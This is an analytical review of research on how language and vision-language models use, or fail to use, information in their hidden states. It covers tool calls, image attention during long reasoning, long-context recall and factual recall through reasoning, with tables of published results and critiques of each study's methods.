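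The decoded belief was simple enough that a linear formula applied directly to the game's history estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did. This is unsurprising, since counting past moves approximates those probabilities. When the researchers stated the decoded belief in the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. Lack of access to the belief was therefore not the only obstacle to higher payoffs.

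The open models had to answer with a single letter, so these results show a gap without written reasoning but not whether reasoning would close it. Sobotka and colleagues also tested commercial models, using the beliefs they stated because their hidden states were unavailable. The letter bias mostly disappeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering. However, the payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason first. Acting on its stated belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games.

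### Deciding when to use a tool

Software agents face a similar choice between calling a tool, such as a search engine, and answering from memory. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked models which tools a task required and then, separately, let them carry it out. The scores cover tasks that depended entirely on tools, and measure how much the tools a model named or used overlapped with the required ones.

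| Model | Tools named | Tools used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruction-tuned | 98.7% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction-tuned | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning model | 98.6% | 55.9% |

The thinking version of Qwen nearly closes the gap between naming the right tools and using them. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons, but its gap is still above 40 points, so reasoning does not reliably close it.

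The instruction-tuned Qwen model's high score on tasks that need tools may also reflect a habit of naming tools whether or not a task needs them, much like always answering "drive" in the car wash puzzle. On tasks that required no tools, it scored only 8.0%, meaning it named at least one tool in 92% of them.

A probe provides a test that does not rely on the model's stated judgement. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools (2026)* reports that hidden states indicated whether a tool was needed even when the agent did not act accordingly. Using the probe's prediction to write the opening of the agent's reply gave a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than prompting the agent to reason before acting. The reasoning prompt therefore left some useful information unused. But, as with Liu and colleagues' warnings about unanswerable questions, the agent received the probe's prediction in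 words and did not have to use its own signal.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning (2026)* suggests that prompts and agent scaffolds help with some tasks and not others because they can draw out a correct judgement only where the hidden states already separate valid answers from invalid ones. Across its planning tasks, probes classified proposed answers as valid or invalid with an average accuracy of 66%, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. On some tasks, the probes did little better than chance. This explanation fits the uneven gains, but confirming it would take an item-by-item comparison like the one for the travel plans.

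## Long reasoning over images: when written text displaces earlier evidence

In the maze tests, borrowed reasoning outweighed the correct grid in the prompt. A model's own reasoning might also outweigh an image. As the chain of reasoning grows, the model attends more to its own text and less to the image, which several papers call visual forgetting. This would be a different problem from the one in Shin's rib-counting test, where a narrow instruction kept models from mentioning a star, because here the instruction stays the same and only the chain gets longer.

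Attention is the step in each layer that brings a weighted average of information from earlier tokens into the current token's hidden state. The weights add up to one, so when some tokens get more weight, the others get less. An image enters the model as hundreds of tokens, each covering a small patch.

The image's share of attention can fall simply because the text gets longer. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that text tokens scored about 2.5 times as high as image tokens on average, before the model converted the scores to weights. Suppose, for simplicity, that each text token gets 2.5 times the weight of each image token, and that the image has 600 tokens. With 100 text tokens, the image's share is 600 / (600 + 250), or 71%. With 1,000, it is 600 / (600 + 2,500), or 19%, although the relative weight of each token hasn't changed.

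### Longer chains and mistakes about the image

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five benchmarks where the answer depends mostly on seeing the image correctly. They also gave less attention to image tokens and more to the instructions.

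These models differ in their training as well as in how much they write, so the researchers also varied the length of reasoning within models. They did this in three ways:

- They capped the number of reasoning tokens.
- They stopped the model partway and added "Wait" to make it continue.
- They subtracted the average hidden state of short chains from that of long ones, and steered the model along the difference.

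Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. The best length was shorter for perception than for maths, but leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both. Some written reasoning therefore helps these models perceive correctly, which we wouldn't expect if text simply crowded out the image.

The evidence on attention is weaker. Heatmaps show less attention to the image when reasoning chains are longer, but Liu and colleagues give no figures for the drop. They also produced the longer chains by steering every layer, which could have changed the attention directly.

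*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) found a similar split between tasks. Compared with direct answers, chain of thought lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points for locating objects and 4.8 for counting them, but raised it by 6.1 for maths. Remarks about rechecking the image became rarer as the reasoning went on, while remarks about rechecking the reasoning peaked in the middle. When the researchers hid essential parts of the image, the models expressed more doubt but seldom declined to answer, much like the models that detected a missing fact in a maths problem but still answered.

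*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) compared free-form reasoning with a scaffold on the same images. For free-form reasoning, the researchers asked models to think step by step. For the scaffold, they asked models to break down the question, organise the information, reason and then summarise. The table gives accuracy on RealWorldQA, a perception benchmark that tests spatial understanding.

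| Model | Direct answer | Free-form reasoning | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 65.1% | 60.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 71.8% | 69.8% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.5% | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.2% | 65.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.3% | 74.6% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.2% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |

Compared with free-form reasoning, the scaffold lowered the four smaller models' scores by 3 to 8 points and raised the three larger models' scores by 1 to 2. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it changed scores on the other four benchmarks by less than a point, so the harm was largely confined to perception.

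Longer chains don't seem to explain the harm. Qwen3-VL-2B lost the most, yet it averaged 4.6 seconds per question with the scaffold and 4.5 without it across the benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-32B took much longer with the scaffold and did better. Sammani and colleagues did not train probes, so it is unclear whether the small models ignored information they had represented or never extracted it from the image.

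### Replacing the image partway through

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested what happens when the written reasoning and the image disagree. They prepared 800 pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. In one pair, an angle measures 60° in the first image and 50° in the second, and the model has to find the supplementary angle. The test has three steps:

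1. The model reasons about the first image and reaches 120°.
2. The researchers replace the image but keep the reasoning, and add a sentence in the model's own voice about checking the figure again.
3. The model continues. The right answer is now 130°.

The researchers recompute the whole context with the new image, so the model has full access to that image. Only the text of the reasoning chain still reflects the old image. Shi and colleagues call this a "probe", meaning a test of the model's answers rather than a classifier trained on hidden states.

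They also varied how much of the chain they kept. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 88.8% with none of the chain to 34.1% with all of it. Keeping just a quarter lowered accuracy to about 68%, averaged over the four benchmarks. Much of what ties the model to the old image therefore comes early in the text.

The 88.8% appears to be the accuracy on the original images. Elsewhere the paper gives 84.4% for the replacement images, which makes the loss about 50 points instead of 55. The table uses the fairer 84.4% baseline and adds a condition in which a user asks the model, in a separate message, to check the image again.

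| Model | New image, no earlier chain | Full chain, model's own reminder | Full chain, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruction-tuned | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, instruction-tuned | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The user's request fully restored the largest thinking model's accuracy, so a long context had not made it unable to read the image. Without the request, the model wrote that it would check the figure but usually continued as if the image had not changed. This failure was just as common when the researchers swapped the image at a point where the model had written on its own that it would check.

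Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, but their measurements only partly support this explanation. At one layer of the largest thinking model, the user's request raised the attention score for image tokens from 0.65 to 2.85, while the model's own reminder raised it from 1.35 to 2.41. The increase was about twice as large after the request, but the resulting scores were similar. Two layers later, the scores after the request and the reminder were almost identical (1.21 and 1.20). Such small differences in attention are unlikely to explain a 51-point difference in accuracy. After a user's request, the model may attend to different parts of the image or rely less on its earlier text.

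Attention does have some effect. Doubling the attention weights on image tokens raised the 8B thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, almost halfway back to 75.8%. But it also reduced the relative weight of the chain, which in this test always describes the wrong image.

In ordinary use the image doesn't change, so a model that has written "the angle is 60°" can use that text to get the right answer without using the image again. The swap test shows that the model usually follows its written reasoning when it conflicts with the image, which matters if the model misread the image at the start. The test doesn't show that attention drift causes errors when the written reasoning is accurate.

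### Forgotten, or copied into the text?

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, argue that models use visual information early and then continue mostly from text. If so, a model whose attention to the image falls is not necessarily neglecting it. In eight models, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens. They then deleted all image tokens after a set number of generated tokens, but kept the text's stored states. The table shows two models' accuracy on HallusionBench (yes-or-no questions about images), WeMath (maths) and LogicVista (visual logic).

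| Image deleted after | HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | WeMath, Qwen3-VL-8B | LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-8B | LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.8% | 72.3% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| 50 tokens | 73.9% | 64.6% | 34.4% | 27.9% |
| 100 tokens | 73.6% | 69.9% | 42.9% | 35.5% |
| 200 tokens | 73.9% | 71.7% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| 300 tokens | 73.8% | 72.0% | 50.7% | 47.5% |

Deleting the image after 50 tokens greatly lowered scores on maths and logic, but deleting it after 200 tokens usually had little effect. Some of the 200-token results are uninformative because the replies had already ended. On HallusionBench, for example, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote only 109 tokens on average. More of Qwen3-VL-32B's replies on LogicVista seem to have run past 200 tokens, and there the later deletion still lowered the score by 5.6 points. But InternVL-3.5-8B lost only 1.3 points on WeMath after the 200-token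 deletion, although it affected many of the model's replies.

The text may carry the visual information in its words or in its hidden states, since the deletion left both in place. The swap test left only the words.

If removing the image changes nothing, we can't tell whether the model has copied everything it needs into the text or has stopped using an image that could still help.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know whether the text contains the particular fact that a later step requires. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, tested this in conversations about an image. They blocked access to the image, to the model's earlier replies, or to both, and measured the loss L, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability:

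substitution = L(neither) − L(text only) − L(image only) + L(both)

Suppose an image contains a red mug and a clock, and the model's first reply mentions only the mug. The losses for two later questions might be:

| Available to the model | What colour is the mug? | What time is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Text only | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Image only | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 2.0 | 2.0 |

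For the mug, substitution is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.6, because either source can replace the other. For the clock, it is 2.0 − 2.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0, because only the image shows the time. Chen and colleagues found that text could replace the image for facts the model had already stated, but not reliably for others. They also found a slightly negative correlation (−0.10) between the attention a region received during the first question and its later usefulness, so low attention is a poor sign that a region is no longer useful.

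Whether image information moves into the text tokens also depends on the kind of information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that spatial relations pass from image tokens to text tokens in the middle layers, whereas object identity passes directly from the image to the final token. For safety judgements, *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) reports that at least 92% of the image's effect remained when the final token's access to the image was blocked, because the text after the image had already taken up the information.

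Applying this test to a single chain of thought would require sorting the facts that later steps need by whether the chain had stated them. A model that neglects the image would make mistakes about unstated facts while the image was still available, and showing the image again would correct them. *More Thinking, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tried showing the image again at regular intervals on ordinary questions, which improved accuracy by only about 1.5% over normal reasoning. Attention drift may therefore reduce accuracy, but the swap test greatly exaggerates how much it does so in ordinary use.

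### A value lost in a long text

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied a similar failure without images and did train probes. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", adds filler text and asks for the value of KEY1. The distance k is the number of filler tokens between the value and the question. In the main tests, the filler repeated the wrong value 12 times. With this filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 99.9% of the time at k = 128, 10.7% at 256 and 0.3% at 512.

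The researchers then looked at cases where the model named a wrong value from a list of about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 73.9% of these cases at k = 256 and in 39.0% at k = 512. The paper's baseline for guessing among 50 candidates is 2%.

However, the prompt assigns only two values. A probe that detected both words, but not which one belonged to KEY1, would be right about half the time. If the question always asks for KEY1, as in the paper's template, the probe could do better by choosing the value that the filler did not repeat. The 73.9% is good evidence that the right word is still decodable, but weaker evidence that the model represents it as the answer. Asking for KEY2 in half of the prompts, and repeating each value equally often, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

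Activation patching suggests where the failure occurs. The researchers paired each failing prompt with one that had the same values but random filler, which the model answered correctly. Unlike the patches from failed chains of thought, which replaced a whole hidden state, these copied the output of only one component of a layer. The score compares the right value's lead over the wrong one, m, before and after the patch:

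restoration = (m after patching − m in the failing run) / (m in the correct run − m in the failing run)

Copying the attention output at a single late layer restored up to 18% of the lost lead in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On a related task, it restored up to 23% in Llama 3.2 3B and up to 36% in Gemma 2 2B. Part of the failure therefore lies in late attention, which fetches information from earlier tokens.

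Karim and colleagues also conclude that late MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, corrupt the answer. Their evidence is that when they copied the last MLP's output from the correct run into the failing run in Qwen, the lead fell by an average of a fifth of the gap between the two runs (a restoration of −0.20). But if that MLP were causing the error, the replacement should have helped. The negative score means that the failing run's own MLP output favoured the right value more than the correct run's did.

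Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score at k = 1,024 from 0 to 399 out of 400. A scaffold could similarly have a model restate the important facts shortly before it answers. But the researchers supplied the correct value in this test, and a model restating its own notes could repeat a mistake, as the models did when they kept describing the old image.

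## Factual recall: reasoning that reaches knowledge a direct answer misses

In the long-text test, the answer was in the prompt, but a question such as "Who wrote this novel?" requires a fact the model learned in training. Reasoning helps considerably with such questions in several models, even though there are no intermediate steps for a chain of thought to work through. Similarly, a goal-stating template helped with the car wash puzzle, and reasoning narrowed the belief-action gap in the maze.

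### Ranking answers the model does not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, know more facts than they express. About 1,700 questions asked who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which record label represents a musician. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it never came up. They then scored every answer in several ways and calculated, for each way of scoring,

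K = pairs where the right answer scores higher than the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Three of the scores use only output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The fourth comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer. If K is clearly higher for the probe than for the other three scores, the paper calls the difference hidden knowledge.

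One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
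| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranks three of them correctly (K = 0.375), the probability of "True" ranks five (0.625), and the probe ranks all eight (1.0). K measures only ranking, however, and the probe scored every answer below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected all six.

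The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, with the gap ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

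Part of the probe's advantage may come from training. The probe learned from labelled answers to other questions, whereas the researchers used the output probabilities as they were. A trained combination of the three output scores would have been a fairer comparison.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that most of the information that seemed hidden inside a model was in its output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it output "yes" every time. A probe distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the relative probability of "yes" and "no" already reached 0.89. Moving the cut-off for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. This concern applies less to *Inside-Out*, which compares its probe with output probabilities. It also ranks answers to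 the same question, so moving a cut-off would not change its results.

The hidden knowledge was hard to use. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, so the probe could often have picked out right answers that the model failed to produce.

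### Switching reasoning on

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps models produce such answers. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and off. Half of the 2,000 questions were of the same four kinds as in *Inside-Out*, and the rest came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions.

The researchers measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give a formula for estimating it from n samples, of which c are right:

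pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right twice. Its pass@1 is 20%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of them include no right answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Reasoning raised pass@k in all three models on both question sets. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of k. The gap often widened as k grew towards 100. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed with more attempts. The paper concludes that reasoning reaches answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

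"Unreachable" can only mean "very unlikely within 100 attempts" here. A model with a 0.5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would fail all 100 about 61% of the time. The distinction hardly matters to a user who asks once.

The gain does not seem to come from breaking questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the more complex ones did not benefit more, although there were few of them. Varied guessing, which can raise pass@k by producing more candidates, does not seem to fully explain the gain either, because accuracy on a single attempt also rose. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) also found that thinking made reasoning models more consistently correct on the same question, which more varied guessing would not be expected to do.

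### Extra computation

One explanation is that reasoning gives the model more computation, since each extra token brings another pass through the layers regardless of its content. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | Four kinds of question |
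|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler in place of reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the benefit did not come only from being in thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved performance up to about 2,048 tokens and lowered it beyond that.

The last row of the table comes from a later part of the study that left out 2% to 4% of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, on a single attempt, filler seems to have provided most of the benefit of reasoning. Over many attempts, filler did worse than real reasoning, which is the paper's evidence that the content of the reasoning also matters. The filler result also suggests that a format that shortens the reasoning could hurt recall even if the text it removed contained nothing useful.

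### Factual priming

The second explanation is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini named the wrong person with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra.

To test priming, the researchers had a language model extract the facts from each chain of thought. They removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, such as the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. They then supplied the remaining facts either in the prompt, with reasoning off, or in place of the model's own reasoning. In both cases, pass@k was much higher with the facts than with filler of similar length. On the four kinds of question, facts in place of reasoning did as well as the full reasoning and used far fewer tokens. With reasoning off, Gemini correctly named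 the tenth king when the prompt included the other nine, but named the seventh when given filler instead.

The removal step left in facts that mentioned the right answer without linking it to the question, so some lists may have contained a hint. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the remaining facts helped less, but still clearly more than filler.

It is less certain that the facts work by priming, because a list of nine kings rules out nine wrong answers and turns the question into an easier one, "Who came next?" The filler controls for length but contains no facts. True facts about an unrelated subject would be a better control because they would show whether the facts have to be related to the question.

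### When the recalled facts are false

A model that supplies its own facts can get them wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 reasoning chains per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of chains with only true facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. They plotted the success rate with a false fact against the success rate without one and fitted a line for each of the two sets. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which they interpret as evidence that false facts reduce accuracy.

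A slope below 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of these rates come from as few as ten chains, so the highest and lowest are partly due to chance. The matching rates in the other group will tend to be less extreme, which flattens the line even if false facts have no effect. The average difference between the two groups on each question would be a better measure. To show that a false fact causes the error, one would also have to replace a true fact in a chain with a false one and see whether the answer changes.

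Keeping only reasoning chains that recalled facts, and only true ones, raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other set. Selecting these chains required a web search, so the model did not achieve the gain from its own knowledge alone.

### Better recall or more willingness to answer?

Reasoning can also raise accuracy by making a model attempt questions it would otherwise decline. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, told models to say "I don't know" if they were unsure. The table compares SimpleQA results with thinking off (minimal for GPT-5) and with a modest amount of thinking. The last column is the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

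| Model | Right | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |

With reasoning, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is good evidence of better recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed about the same, so much of its gain may come from being more willing to answer. The filler and priming experiments also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and declining to answer would count as a failure in them. Filler might therefore have helped partly by making the model more willing to guess.

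Thinking for longer improved accuracy little in most of the 14 models tested. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at high instead of low effort, 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined at low effort. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 30 models with and without thinking and reports that 18 of them had higher factual accuracy with it. The average change was +2.3 points, and changes for individual models ranged from −11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to +17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

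### The same cue for trivia and maths

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether models that already reason by default recall more when "think step-by-step" is added to the prompt. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and competition math problems from MATH.

| Model | TriviaQA | TriviaQA with cue | MATH | MATH with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
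| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1% | 61.2% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 55.1% | 56.1% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 12.7% | 12.8% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% | 91.5% | 90.4% | 91.6% |

The cue raised recall in all four models and lowered maths accuracy in three, so its effect depended on the task. But the evidence that it harms maths is weak, because only OLMo's drop was statistically significant and GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Ma and Hewitt suggest that training has already taught these models to reason well in maths, leaving more room for improvement in recall.

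The cue has a far smaller effect than reasoning itself. When the researchers forced GPT-OSS-20B to leave its reasoning empty, its TriviaQA score fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to trivia questions raised the score to 70.0%, although the average chain grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. The trained model often named the correct answer earlier in its chain instead of working towards it through more facts, so it may have learned to reason better or just to recall more directly.

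### Does reasoning recover the facts a probe finds?

*Inside-Out* shows that a probe can rank the right answer first even when the model never produces it, and *Thinking to Recall* shows that reasoning produces answers that direct attempts miss. None of these studies tests whether the facts that probes detect are the same ones that reasoning recovers. *Thinking to Recall* used no probes, and the two studies tested different models.

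Calderon and colleagues come closest, using behaviour instead of hidden states. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it, without thinking, after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They count the fact as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For example, it must say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

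GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without thinking they failed this test for roughly a quarter to a third of them. Among reasoning models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those it had not encoded. We would expect this difference if reasoning gives access to stored facts. The measure is imperfect, because the passage may help a model infer the answer, and missing one of the four questions counts as not knowing the fact.

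Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for recoverable facts by supplying only the first token of the right answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of errors on longer answers in 16 models. With 16 sampled chains of thought per question, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. The first rate is only moderately higher than the second, and a first token can give the answer away. For example, someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may still guess Paris from a "P".

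Researchers could test this directly by taking an open model with a thinking mode, such as Qwen3-32B, and collecting questions it gets wrong with thinking off. Suppose a probe ranks the right answer first on 40 of 200 such questions. If reasoning then corrects 24 of those 40 but only 24 of the other 160, the probe has identified many of the facts that reasoning can recover. The researchers would need to compare questions whose right answers had similar output probabilities, because an answer the model almost gave may be easier to find with both the probe and reasoning.
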